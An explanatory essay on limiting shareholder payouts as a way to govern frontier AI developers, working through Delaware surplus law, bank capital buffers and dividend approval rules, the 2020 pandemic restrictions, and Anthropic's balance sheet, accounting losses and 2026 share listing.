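# Limits on Shareholder Payouts as a Tool for Governing Frontier AI Companies

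## What shareholder payouts are and why a government might restrict them

A shareholder payout is a transfer of a company's money or assets to its owners in their capacity as owners. Most payouts are dividends, which go to every holder of a class of shares, or buybacks, in which the company buys its own shares. A payout restriction is a rule or contract term that forbids, caps, delays or sets conditions on payouts. Governments restrict the payouts of banks, insurers, defence contractors and water companies. Lenders restrict their borrowers' payouts, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for some years capped what its investors could earn. Some proposals would extend these restrictions to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability.

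### How money reaches the owners

Larkfield Inc., an invented company, has $40 million in cash and $60 million in buildings and equipment, and it owes lenders $50 million. Its equity, which is its assets minus its debts, is $50 million. The company has 10 million shares, and for simplicity each is worth an equal part of the equity, or $5. The founder holds 4 million shares, an investment fund holds another 4 million, and the employees hold 2 million.

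If Larkfield pays a dividend of $1 a share, its cash and equity each fall by $10 million. The founder receives $4 million and still owns 40% of the company, which is now worth less. If Larkfield instead spends the $10 million buying back the employees' 2 million shares, cash and equity fall by the same amount, but all the money goes to the employees. The founder receives no cash, but their stake rises from 40% to 50%.

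A tender offer is an organised offer to buy shares from existing holders, often employees, at a stated price. If Larkfield buys the shares, the tender offer is a buyback. If an outside investor buys them, the employees receive the same $10 million, but Larkfield's cash and equity do not change.

| | Cash | Equity | Shares | Founder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any payout | $40m | $50m | 10m | 40% |
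| Dividend of $1 a share | $30m | $40m | 10m | 40% |
| Buyback, or tender offer that Larkfield funds | $30m | $40m | 8m | 50% |
| Tender offer that an outsider funds | $40m | $50m | 10m | 40% |

The Delaware law firm Morris Nichols also counts redemptions as shareholder payouts. In a redemption, a company takes back shares under terms attached to them, which affects its cash and equity in the same way as a buyback. A restriction on dividends alone would therefore still let companies pay shareholders through buybacks and redemptions.

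### Equity is a source of funding

Equity capital is the part of a company's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before creditors do. People often speak of it as money the company keeps in reserve. The Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* uses a house purchase to explain why this is wrong. A buyer who makes a $30,000 down payment uses that money, together with the mortgage, to pay for the house rather than setting it aside.

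Arguments about banks often confuse capital with cash held in reserve. In *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues*, Admati and Hellwig (2024) list this mistake first among 44 flawed claims, and they quote a US senator who said at a hearing that higher requirements meant "more capital on the sidelines". In their example, a bank has $97 billion in deposits and $3 billion in equity, and it keeps $15 billion of its assets in cash. If it loses $4 billion on its loans, it has $96 billion of assets against $97 billion of debts, so it is insolvent despite its cash. Had it raised $85 billion from depositors and $15 billion from shareholders, the same loss would have left it with $11 billion of equity.

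Larkfield can likewise skip its dividend and spend the $10 million on a new building. Its cash falls, but its equity stays the same if the building is worth what it cost. If it spends the money on a project that fails, it loses $10 million of equity even though shareholders received nothing. A payout restriction limits how much money goes to shareholders, but it has no effect on how the company uses the money it keeps.

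### The limit that company law already sets

Ordinary company law restricts payouts too, though gently. Delaware matters most here because so many large American companies incorporate there. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company may buy back its ordinary shares only out of "surplus", with a narrow exception for shares that it retires. Surplus is what remains after two subtractions:

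surplus = (total assets − total liabilities) − capital

For shares with a par value (a face value the company assigns when it creates them), "capital" in this formula is by default the sum of those par values. A board may also pay dividends out of surplus or, if there is none, out of net profits from the current or previous financial year. Directors who wilfully or negligently break these rules are personally liable for the full amount, with interest, for six years.

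This test is less strict than it sounds because par value is typically a nominal amount, as Faegre Drinker's *Delaware Court Offers New Guidance for Boards on Paying Dividends* (2021) notes. If Larkfield's shares have a par value of one cent, its capital is $100,000 and its surplus is $49.9 million. Under the surplus test, the board could borrow $9.9 million and pay it to shareholders along with the $40 million in cash. Larkfield would then own $60 million of buildings and equipment and owe $59.9 million, so any loss above $100,000 would make it insolvent.

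Boards also have considerable discretion over how surplus is measured. In *Klang v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers* (1997), the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld a buyback by a supermarket chain that had taken on new debt and bought half of its shares through a tender offer at $36 each. Afterwards, the company's books showed a deficit of more than $100 million. The board relied on an investment firm that valued the business as a going concern at $1.8 billion, net of current liabilities, against $1.46 billion of long-term debt, which implied equity of about $346 million. The court's reasoning was reasonable, because if assets really have risen in value, creditors can claim that value even if the accounts don't show it. But the board does the valuing, and judges defer to it unless the method was unreasonable or the result comes close to fraud. The court acknowledged that surplus "bears no necessary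 relation to the financial health of a corporation".

Uncertain claims are even harder to handle. In 2015 the chemicals company DuPont spun off Chemours, which took on a large share of DuPont's pollution liabilities. Chemours then spent about $1.07 billion on buybacks and $667 million on dividends while lawsuits piled up. The size of the claims kept changing. DuPont had certified a maximum of $128 million for one group of cases in Ohio, but the two companies settled them in 2017 for $670.7 million. Shareholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery (*In re The Chemours Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). They argued that the board had left the biggest claims out when it measured surplus, because accounting rules recognise a liability only when it is both probable and reasonably estimable.

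The judge dismissed the suit. The complaint did not show that the company's reserves had omitted those claims, or that counting them would have wiped out the surplus, and most of the dividends were lawful anyway because recent profits covered them. The statute also makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records and expert advisers. The significance of this outcome is limited, since Chemours was solvent and the plaintiffs did not allege that the payouts had hurt any creditor. Still, the argument over probable and possible claims concerned pollution that had already happened. The surplus test takes no account of a disaster that a company might cause next year, because it is not yet a liability.

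In *Legal Capital*, Armour (2006) concludes that legal capital rules, which include the surplus test, are no longer an appropriate way to protect creditors. A bank that lends to Larkfield can write payout limits into the loan, but people whom Larkfield might injure have no chance to set such limits.

### What a restriction can be for

**A cushion for losses and victims.** A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to behaviour. Someone with $30,000 of assets who faces $100,000 of liability will treat it just like a liability of $30,000, because that is the most he can lose. Give the accident a probability of 1%:

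- With $100,000 of assets, the expected cost to the injurer is 1% × $100,000 = $1,000.
- With $30,000 of assets, it is 1% × $30,000 = $300.

A $500 precaution that removes the risk is worth buying because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm, but only the richer injurer has a reason to buy it.

In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *L*. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for whatever harm they cause, a risk-neutral injurer with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. Injurers take less care as *y* falls, and below some level of assets they take none. Such injurers also take up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.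 The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because an injurer who takes due care owes nothing, which gives even someone who could not pay the full damages a strong reason to take it.

Shavell treats *y*, the assets available to pay for harm, as fixed, but a company's directors reduce it whenever they declare a dividend. If Larkfield had paid out its whole surplus, its owners would have $100,000 at stake in the business and $49.9 million out of the company's reach. A payout restriction stops *y* from falling in this way.

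A payout restriction cannot raise *y*, however. To do that, Shavell considers requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets before they enter a business (he notes that Delaware required none). He objects that such a rule shuts out the wrong people. A chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of damage but have expected losses of only $100,000, so a $2 million minimum would exclude operators who could comfortably cover the expected losses. Shavell repeats this objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). It largely doesn't apply to a payout restriction, since a company with few assets can still enter the business. But a payout restriction also does least about the companies with the least to lose.

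A government may want a company to spend money on something specific, such as repairs or safety work, and may see dividends as a competing use of the same cash. Blocking payouts keeps the cash in the company, but the company can still use it to buy a competitor or raise salaries. If the goal is to get that specific spending, the government has to require it directly, and a payout restriction can at most support that requirement.

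A payout restriction can serve as a **penalty for non-compliance**. A regulator suspends payouts when a company misses a target or breaks a rule, regardless of how much equity it has, and lifts the suspension when the company complies. Unlike a fine, the suspension leaves money in the business, which helps if the company needs it to fix the problem. But it hurts only owners who were expecting a payout, so shareholders in a growing company that plans to reinvest everything for a decade lose very little.

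**A limit on private gain from risk.** Suppose Larkfield can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $60 million or doing $150 million of damage. On average the world loses $45 million. Larkfield's owners can lose no more than their $50 million of equity, so they gain $5 million on average and will want to go ahead. If a government caps their gain at $40 million, they lose $5 million on average and will decline. Because the cap applies to all gains, it would also deter them from a venture with an even chance of gaining $60 million or losing $45 million, even though that is a good bet for everyone.

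Preserving an equity cushion and limiting private gain call for conflicting rules. Limits that preserve the cushion should tighten when equity is low, while limits on private gain have to bind when profits are high. Delaying payouts is enough to preserve the cushion, because the money stays in the company for as long as the danger lasts. Delay does little to limit private gain, since undistributed profits still belong to the shareholders and raise the share price. To limit that gain, a rule has to cap the total that owners may ever receive. It also has to cover tender offers funded by outsiders, which a rule about Larkfield's cushion can ignore.

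### Four forms, and the work each makes for the enforcer

A ban on payouts is the easiest limit to enforce. The enforcer needs to notice that a payment has happened and know that it counts as a payout. The rule must define payouts carefully, because a company can also benefit its owners by giving them low-interest loans or overpaying for something they sell it.

A cap on payouts requires a number and a way of measuring against it. Delaware's surplus test is in effect a cap, but it depends on how the company's assets are valued, and *Klang* shows that a board that values the assets itself can loosen the cap. An enforcer who wants a firm cap has to fix the accounting method in advance or audit the result.

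Under a conditional limit, a company can pay its shareholders freely until a measure crosses a set threshold, such as when its equity falls too low or it fails an inspection. The hard part is choosing a measure that changes before trouble arrives and that the company can't easily manipulate. After that, the enforcer has to keep the data current and accurate, but it needs little judgement or courage because the limit applies automatically.

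Prior approval, which requires a regulator, public official or creditor to consent before a payout, is the most demanding restriction. An official needs staff who can read the company's accounts and forecasts, and grounds for refusal that will survive a challenge. But the official can consider factors that no formula captures, such as many unresolved lawsuits. In Delaware, a corporation under the state's banking law may reduce its capital stock only with the approval of the State Bank Commissioner, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 5. Banking § 746*. The board of an ordinary Delaware corporation decides on a buyback itself, and anyone who objects must go to court and prove the directors wrong. Prior approval instead requires the company to justify the payout before making it.

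## Bank and insurance rules: how a regulator approves dividends and buybacks

American bank regulators use two of these forms. A conditional limit automatically cuts a bank's payouts as its equity falls towards the legal minimum, and some payouts also need an official's consent in advance. National banks, which have a federal charter, have needed consent for some dividends since 1959. The automatic limit for large banks took its present form in 2020.

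A bank's equity also protects uninsured depositors if the bank fails, as Kobulsky (2025) notes in *Common Capital Distributions Among Community Banking Organizations Requiring Federal Reserve Approval*. Insured depositors have a government guarantee, so they have little reason to care what their bank pays its owners. Customers don't negotiate payout limits when they open an account, so the supervisor sets them.

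### A minimum, and a buffer on top of it

The main ratio in bank regulation divides a bank's common equity tier 1 capital by its risk-weighted assets. Common equity tier 1 is roughly ordinary shareholders' equity minus items, such as goodwill, that would be worth little in a crisis. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of the bank's assets, each multiplied by a factor for its riskiness.

Brannock Bancorp, another invented company, owns $60 billion of US government bonds, $100 billion of home mortgages and $150 billion of business loans. The standard US weights are 0% for the bonds, 50% for ordinary mortgages and 100% for the business loans:

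risk-weighted assets = (0 × $60bn) + (0.5 × $100bn) + (1 × $150bn) = $200bn

Brannock has $20 billion of common equity tier 1, so its ratio is 10%. The legal minimum is 4.5%, or $9 billion.

A banking group with $100 billion or more in assets must also hold a stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) models how each large bank would fare in a severe hypothetical recession. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the buffer is then the greater of 2.5% and this sum:

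(ratio before the test − lowest projected ratio in the test) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

If the Fed projects that Brannock's ratio would fall from 10% to 7.6%, the first part of its buffer is 2.4%. Brannock plans to pay $1.2 billion in dividends over the four quarters, which is 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is therefore 3%, or $6 billion, and it needs a ratio above 7.5% to avoid any limit on payouts.

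The formula adds planned dividends to the buffer, so if Brannock's board plans to pay another $400 million in dividends, the buffer grows by $400 million. The bank therefore has to hold the equity for a year of dividends before it starts paying them. The formula does not include planned buybacks.

The eight or so banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system carry a surcharge too. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), JPMorgan Chase needs 11.5%: the 4.5% minimum, a 2.5% stress buffer and a 4.5% surcharge. American Express needs 7%. DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American arm, has the highest requirement at 16%, including a stress buffer of 11.5%. Of the 33 groups listed, 14 have the 2.5% floor as their stress buffer, two of them only because the Fed has not yet set one from a test. For the other twelve, the modelled losses and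 planned dividends were too small to raise the buffer above the floor.

### The sliding scale

A bank that falls into its buffer can keep operating without breaking the law, but it can pay out only a fraction of its recent income. The eCFR's *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulation, lists the fractions.

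The base for the calculation is "eligible retained income", which is the greater of two amounts:

- net income over the past four quarters, minus payouts not already deducted from it (and their tax effects)
- average quarterly net income over the same period

Suppose bad loans a few years ago cost Brannock much of its equity. It now has $12.6 billion, a ratio of 6.3%. That is 1.8 points above the minimum, so Brannock has 60% of its 3% buffer left. Over the past four quarters it earned $2 billion and paid out $1.2 billion. Its earnings minus payouts were $800 million and its average quarterly earnings were $500 million, so its eligible retained income is the larger amount, $800 million.

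| Buffer left | Brannock's ratio | Share it may pay out | Most it may pay this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100% of the requirement | Above 7.5% | No limit | No limit |
| Over 75%, up to 100% | Over 6.75%, up to 7.5% | 60% | $480m |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | Over 6%, up to 6.75% | 40% | $320m |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | Over 5.25%, up to 6% | 20% | $160m |
| 25% or less | 5.25% or less | 0% | Nothing |

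With 60% of its buffer left, Brannock is in the 40% band and may pay out $320 million this quarter. The limit covers dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses together, so the usual $300 million dividend leaves only $20 million for buybacks and bonuses. Including bonuses is sensible because managers could otherwise protect their own pay by cutting only what shareholders get. If the ratio falls below 6%, the board has to cut the dividend roughly in half.

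A bank whose eligible retained income is negative and whose buffer has fallen below the stress requirement may not make any payouts, whichever band it is in. The Fed can make exceptions on request if the payment would not undermine the purpose of the rule or the bank's safety. The example uses one capital ratio. In practice, a bank applies the scale to whichever of several ratios sets the strictest limit, and the largest banks must also pass a test that ignores risk weights.

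The bands have survived the deregulation of 2025 and 2026, but the size of the buffer is still subject to change. In February 2026 the Fed froze existing stress buffers until 2027 while it took public comment on its models. On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to make the stress test more open and its results less volatile. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6–1 and that the Fed will average results over two years. If a bank's projected loss rises from 2 points to 4, the average is 3, so the requirement takes an extra year to reflect the full increase.

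A larger revision is still pending. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that March 2026 proposals by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 4.8%. Her predecessor, Michael Barr, had proposed raising them by about 20%. An automatic limit spares officials from confronting a particular bank, but they still have to decide how high to set the trigger, and banks lobby over that instead.

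### When a bank has to ask

For the largest banks, the scale has replaced most of the old consent requirements. Before 2020, they needed the Federal Reserve's approval to pay out more than they had listed in their annual capital plans. The Fed's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020), the rule that created the stress capital buffer, ended that requirement. Banks going beyond their plans would instead face "automatic distribution limitations" if their ratios fell too low, according to a Fed staff memo republished by the Financial Services Forum (2025), an association of the largest American banks.

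A large bank still needs the Fed's approval for payouts once it has to rewrite its capital plan. It must do so within 30 days if its risks, finances or corporate structure change materially, or if the Fed finds serious weaknesses in the plan. In its request, the bank must explain the purpose, amount and funding of the payout, and the Fed can ask for a new estimate of how the bank would do in a severe recession. The Fed considers whether the plan's assumptions are reasonable, how the bank did in stress tests, and what supervisors already know about it.

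A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Corporate practices* (2023) covers buybacks by smaller holding companies (the parent companies of banks). A company must notify the Fed before a buyback if that purchase, plus its net purchases over the previous 12 months, comes to 10% or more of its net worth. For example, a company with a net worth of $800 million that has bought back $50 million of shares in the past 12 months and issued none can buy another $29 million without notice. A $35 million purchase would require notice because it would bring the total to $85 million, above the $80 million threshold. The Fed may refuse a buyback that would be unsafe or unsound or would break a law, an order or an agreement with the Fed.

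Companies that are well managed, well capitalised before and after the buyback, and free of unresolved supervisory problems do not have to give notice. So the rule applies mostly to companies that examiners already worry about, and it does not apply to the large groups that file capital plans.

A share buyback normally reduces a bank's permanent capital. To make any such reduction, a national bank needs approval from its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and a two-thirds vote of its shareholders. The OCC considers whether the bank's capital would still be adequate and whether the change fits any capital plan the bank has agreed with the OCC.

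| Payout | Who decides | How fast | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any payout by a large group that must rewrite its capital plan | The Fed's Board, or a regional Reserve Bank with the Board's agreement | 30 days from a complete request | Written reasons; 15 days to ask for a hearing, which the Board need not grant; no payment meanwhile |
| Buyback that takes a smaller holding company to 10% of net worth | Reserve Bank, which may refer it to the Board | 15 days, or 30 if referred | Written reasons; 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Board must order if important facts are in dispute |
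| Reduction of a national bank's capital | OCC | 15 days for banks eligible for expedited review | The bank may not go ahead |
| Dividend above a national bank's income test | OCC supervisory office | No deadline in the statute | The bank may not go ahead |

A supervisor can also require an individual bank to get consent for certain payments. Kobulsky notes that a written agreement after an enforcement action may require approval for dividends, buybacks and interest on some of the bank's debt. This is similar to the penalty for non-compliance in the previous section, except that the supervisor usually wants the bank to rebuild its capital as well as change its behaviour.

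### The three-year income test

Most of the consent rules above apply to troubled banks, but the dividend test in the U.S. Code applies to every national bank every year. A bank needs the OCC's approval to pay more in dividends in a year than its net income for that year plus the income it retained in the previous two, minus certain required transfers. State-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System face a matching test under the Fed's rules.

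Take a national bank with these results:

| | Net income | Dividends | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| 2025 | $40m | $35m | $5m |
| 2026 | $30m | to be decided | |

In 2026 it can pay $55 million ($30 million + $20 million + $5 million) without approval. That is more than it earned this year, because it retained some of its earnings from the previous two. A $70 million dividend would need approval.

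Now suppose the bank loses a lawsuit in 2026 and ends the year with a $40 million loss. The sum is −$40 million + $20 million + $5 million = −$15 million, so any dividend needs approval. In 2027 the sum still includes the $40 million loss and only $5 million from 2025, so the bank has to earn more than $35 million before it can pay a dividend without approval. The loss drops out of the sum in 2029.

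This test is much harder to manipulate than Delaware's surplus test because it uses reported income. The supermarket's board in *Klang* could justify a buyback by revaluing the business, but a bank's directors can't create dividend capacity that way. However, reported income is a poor guide to how much equity a bank has. A bank with a very large capital cushion needs approval after one bad year, while a thinly capitalised bank with three good years does not. A separate rule, in the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, prohibits a national bank from paying any dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.

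The OCC's *Bulletin 1994-41* (1994) gives examples of how officials might use their discretion. In one, the supervisory office approves a bank's request for one year, on condition that the bank keeps a specific level of capital. In another, a bank has lost a major lawsuit that cost more than its combined net profits for the current year and the two before it, and it asks for advance permission to pay dividends from future income. The office refuses because the lawsuit has strained the bank's capital. Officials could consider why the income had disappeared and whether the bank needed time to rebuild, whereas a formula would have treated the two banks alike if their figures matched.

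### What silence means

State insurance law is similar but differs in what happens when the regulator does not act. States are the main regulators of insurance, and most follow a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate. Under the model, an insurer that belongs to a larger group must notify its state commissioner before paying an "extraordinary" dividend. The insurer may pay if the commissioner does not object within 30 days.

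Under the model law, a dividend is extraordinary if, together with other payouts in the previous 12 months, it exceeds the lesser of 10% of the insurer's surplus and its annual income (with some differences between life and other insurers). Surplus means assets minus liabilities under insurance accounting rules. Some states use the greater of the two amounts instead. For an insurer with $500 million of surplus and $80 million of income, the threshold is $50 million under the model law and $80 million in those states, so a $70 million dividend is extraordinary only under the model law.

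The 30-day rule protects insurers from an office that never answers, but it also means that an understaffed office approves dividends by default, and policyholders bear the risk. Under the national-bank dividend test, an unanswered request leaves the money in the bank, so delay hurts the applicant instead.

Banking also has some deemed approval. Under the eCFR's *Changes in permanent capital of a national bank*, the OCC is deemed to have approved certain capital reductions if it does not respond within 15 days. But only eligible banks and qualifying community banks can use this expedited track, and the OCC can remove an application from it before the 15 days are up. Treating silence as approval is reasonable when an examiner has recently found the bank sound. It would be much riskier for a regulator still learning to read the accounts of the companies it supervised.

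### The restrictions of 2020

The Fed adopted its automatic scale in March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the American economy. On 15 March the eight largest banks announced that they would stop buybacks until the end of June. On 25 June the Fed decided that the scale was not enough. For the third quarter, it barred large banks from buying back shares and capped their dividends. A bank could pay no more than it had in the second quarter, and no more than its average quarterly net income over the previous year. The Fed also told the banks to resubmit their capital plans, one of the events after which they need approval for payouts.

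Under these limits, most banks kept their dividends unchanged. Wells Fargo, whose income had collapsed, cut its quarterly dividend from 51 cents a share to 10. The Fed extended the limits to the fourth quarter, then allowed buybacks again from January 2021, provided that dividends and buybacks together stayed within average quarterly income. It lifted the restrictions after June 2021 for banks that had passed that year's stress test.

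The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro-area banks, went further. On 27 March 2020 it recommended that banks pay no dividends for 2019 or 2020, and buy back no shares, until at least 1 October. In July it extended this to 1 January 2021. In December it recommended that banks keep any payouts below 15% of their combined profit for 2019 and 2020 and to no more than 0.2% of risk-weighted assets, whichever was lower. For a bank with €4 billion of profit over the two years and €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, the two limits were €600 million and €400 million, so it could pay up to €400 million. The ECB let the recommendation lapse at the end of September 2021. It was never legally binding, but banks that depend on their supervisor's goodwill overwhelmingly followed it.

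One reason to restrict even banks that were far above their minimums is that a bank that cuts its dividend alone looks weak, so each bank prefers to wait for another to go first. When all banks are restricted, a cut no longer signals weakness. The automatic scale can also discourage lending when a government wants more of it. If Brannock has $14.8 billion of equity, its ratio is 7.4% and the scale limits its payouts. It can escape the limit by retaining income or by letting just over $2.7 billion of business loans run off, since $14.8 billion is 7.5% of roughly $197.3 billion. A general restriction removes this incentive to shrink, because it applies whatever the bank's ratio.

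### What the restrictions did

The best-known estimates of the effects of the European restrictions come from a 2021 study by ECB economists, published in the ECB's *Macroprudential Bulletin*. The economists compared banks that held back planned dividends with other euro-area banks, before and after the recommendation. Relative to the other banks, those that held back dividends increased their lending by about 2.4% and their provisions (sums set aside for loans they expect to go bad) by about 5.5%.

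The provisions result may be more useful for payout rules in other industries. A bank that wants to pay a dividend has a reason to be optimistic about its bad loans, because each dollar of provisions reduces its income and equity. If it can't pay the dividend, it gains less from that optimism. If that explains the finding, a payout restriction can make a company's accounts more accurate as well as preserve its capital.

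Neither number cleanly isolates the effect of the restriction. Banks that had planned large dividends were probably healthier, and so may have been readier to lend anyway. In the same weeks, governments were also guaranteeing loans and supervisors were relaxing other capital rules. *Supervisory policy stimulus* (2023), a later working paper by Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza, used records of individual loans, which make it easier to separate what banks were willing to lend from what firms wanted to borrow. It also found that the recommendation supported credit, especially to smaller and financially constrained firms. But the three researchers work at or with central banks, including the one that made the policy. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

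On 1 April 2020, after British regulators had persuaded the large UK banks to cancel their dividends, HSBC's shares fell by about 9%, while the London market as a whole fell by about 4%. A single day in the middle of a crash is weak evidence. *Payout Restrictions and Bank Risk-Shifting* (Kroen, 2022) provides better evidence by comparing how investors priced American banks' shares and debt around the Fed's announcements. When the Fed restricted payouts, the affected banks' shares fell and their debt gained value. The opposite happened when it lifted the restrictions. This is consistent with the idea that money left in a bank makes its lenders safer at the shareholders' expense.

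### Do restrictions make equity more expensive?

Bankers' main complaint is that such interventions make equity more expensive for banks even after the restrictions are lifted. If investors learn that a supervisor may stop dividends whenever the economy turns bad, they will pay less for bank shares. Banks will then find it harder to sell new shares when they most need equity, and may pass the added cost on to borrowers.

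Shareholders still own the money a bank retains, so the share price should make up for most of the missing dividend. It will not make up for all of it, because some of the benefit goes to lenders, who are more likely to be repaid. Shareholders do lose that part, but for society it is mostly a transfer, and where the government insures deposits, some of it goes back to the public.

More equity also makes each share safer. Imagine a bank with $100 of assets that may gain or lose $2 in a year. Its shareholders could gain or lose 40% of their equity if they have $5 in the bank, but only 20% if they have $10. Investors should therefore accept a lower return when the bank has more equity, which is the core of Admati and Hellwig's case against treating equity as inherently expensive.

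These replies answer a complaint about capital better than one about unpredictability. The ECB extended its restrictions more than once, and shareholders who had expected their money in October 2020 had to wait until the following autumn for normal payouts. An investor who needs income, or who doubts that managers will use the retained cash well, has good reason to object to the delay. The bankers' complaint is therefore fair, but it mainly supports rules like the sliding scale, which let investors work out in advance what will happen at each ratio. A higher cost of new shares may also have little effect on a profitable bank, which can rebuild its equity from earnings, but it would immediately affect a company that sells shares every year to stay in business.

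### Why approval works for banks

Banks report their capital every quarter using regulators' definitions, so an official who refuses a dividend can point to the bank's capital ratio, the required minimum and the gap between them. Kobulsky recalls that examiners once judged each bank's capital case by case. The ratios replaced much of that judgement and gave the remaining decisions a common starting point, which also makes a refusal easier to defend at a hearing.

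The official can also draw on teams of examiners who work full-time on each of the largest banks. Supervisors can demand data on individual exposures and on the models a bank uses to estimate its losses. When a bank asks for a payout, the Fed can check the request against years of confidential findings, and a 30-day deadline would be unrealistic if the staff had to start without them.

Most importantly, the harm that bank supervisors fear reduces the capital they measure. When borrowers default, the bank writes down its loans, its equity falls and the limits on its payouts tighten. But the measure can miss losses, even when supervisors have examiners and the legal power to intervene. Silicon Valley Bank's parent reported a common equity tier 1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, well above the level that would have limited payouts, because the rules let it leave out some $15 billion of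 unrealised losses on bonds that it said it would hold to maturity. Depositors noticed the losses, and the bank failed in March 2023.

That failure involved ordinary bonds with published prices. A capital ratio, like Delaware's surplus test, leaves out harm that a chemical plant or an AI model has not yet done to outsiders, so a supervisor who relied on it could see the ratio improve while the danger grew.

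## Anthropic's balance sheet and a bank's: what capital means in each

Most of the money a bank uses is borrowed. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, ended 2025 with about $4.4 trillion of assets and $362 billion of equity, according to its annual report, so its equity was about 8% of its assets. (Its regulatory ratio is higher because risk-weighted assets are smaller than total assets.) It owed depositors about $2.6 trillion and had lent out about $1.5 trillion. Many depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while the borrowers have years to repay.

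Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, gets most of its money from investors who cannot ask for it back. On 26 October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to Mint's report on the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. On 30 June 2026 it held $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

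So Anthropic still had 93% as much money as investors had ever given it. The $9.4 billion difference is close to its operating losses of $11.7 billion since the start of 2024. Most of the money was new. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports cash and short-term investments of $20.28 billion at the end of 2025.

A bank supervisor's usual measures leave out most of what could go wrong with a company like Anthropic, which looks extremely safe by those measures.

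### Why the accounts show an $80.7 billion loss

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Other non-operating items account for about $7.7 billion.

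A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, $10 million and can swap the loan for 2 million shares. At $5 a share, those shares are worth $10 million. If the share price rises to $15, they are worth $30 million. Larkfield then records a $20 million loss if it carries the note at its current value, even though it has paid nobody. When the investor takes the shares, the $30 million liability disappears and equity rises by $30 million.

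Anthropic's recorded losses rose steeply because the value of its shares did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the $80 billion figure for this reason and notes that the holders had in effect already converted. He puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an "adjusted" operating income of $1.6 billion, which leaves out some costs. Depending on the measure, Anthropic lost $80.7 billion, lost $0.7 billion or made $1.6 billion in the same six months.

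This matters for any payout rule that relies on reported income, such as the three-year test for national banks. Anthropic lost almost $42 billion in 2025, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Its operating losses over those 21 months came to only about $9.3 billion. If the three-year test applied to Anthropic and the company broke even in the last quarter of 2026, it would have to earn more than $146 billion in 2027 before it could pay any dividend without approval.

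The error can also go in the opposite direction. If Anthropic's prospects had worsened while the notes were outstanding, the notes would have lost value and the company would have recorded a gain. A test based on net income would then have allowed it to pay more in dividends just as its prospects were getting worse. Banks' accounts can be distorted too, but when a bank writes down a loan, it usually expects to receive less money.

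### The November listing and the dividend policy

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The most widely reported total for the sale is $107.3 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) divides this into $81.3 billion from the public offering, at $83 a share, and $26 billion from a private share sale to companies including several of Anthropic's suppliers.

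That total includes about $2 billion that went to the co-founders, who sold 23.6 million of the shares. It also leaves out another 147 million shares that the banks managing the offering then bought from Anthropic under an option. With these included, the public offering came to about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). The private sale brings the company's proceeds to about $117.6 billion.

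Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The new money brings the total to roughly $250 billion, before fees and fourth-quarter spending.

Anthropic states in its prospectus that it does not expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future" and plans to spend the proceeds on computing, staff and general purposes. This does not limit what the board may decide later. Because Anthropic expects to pay no dividends, a legal ban on them would cost its shareholders little today and would keep no additional money in the company.

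Anthropic's board, which would decide on any payout, runs a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the directors. That may make a reckless payout less likely. But Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees, many of whom own shares, together overrule the trust.

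### How large the compute commitments are

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity over future years. Anthropic's commitments are several times larger than all the money it has raised, and published totals range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. The totals differ because Anthropic kept signing contracts and reporters counted different things.

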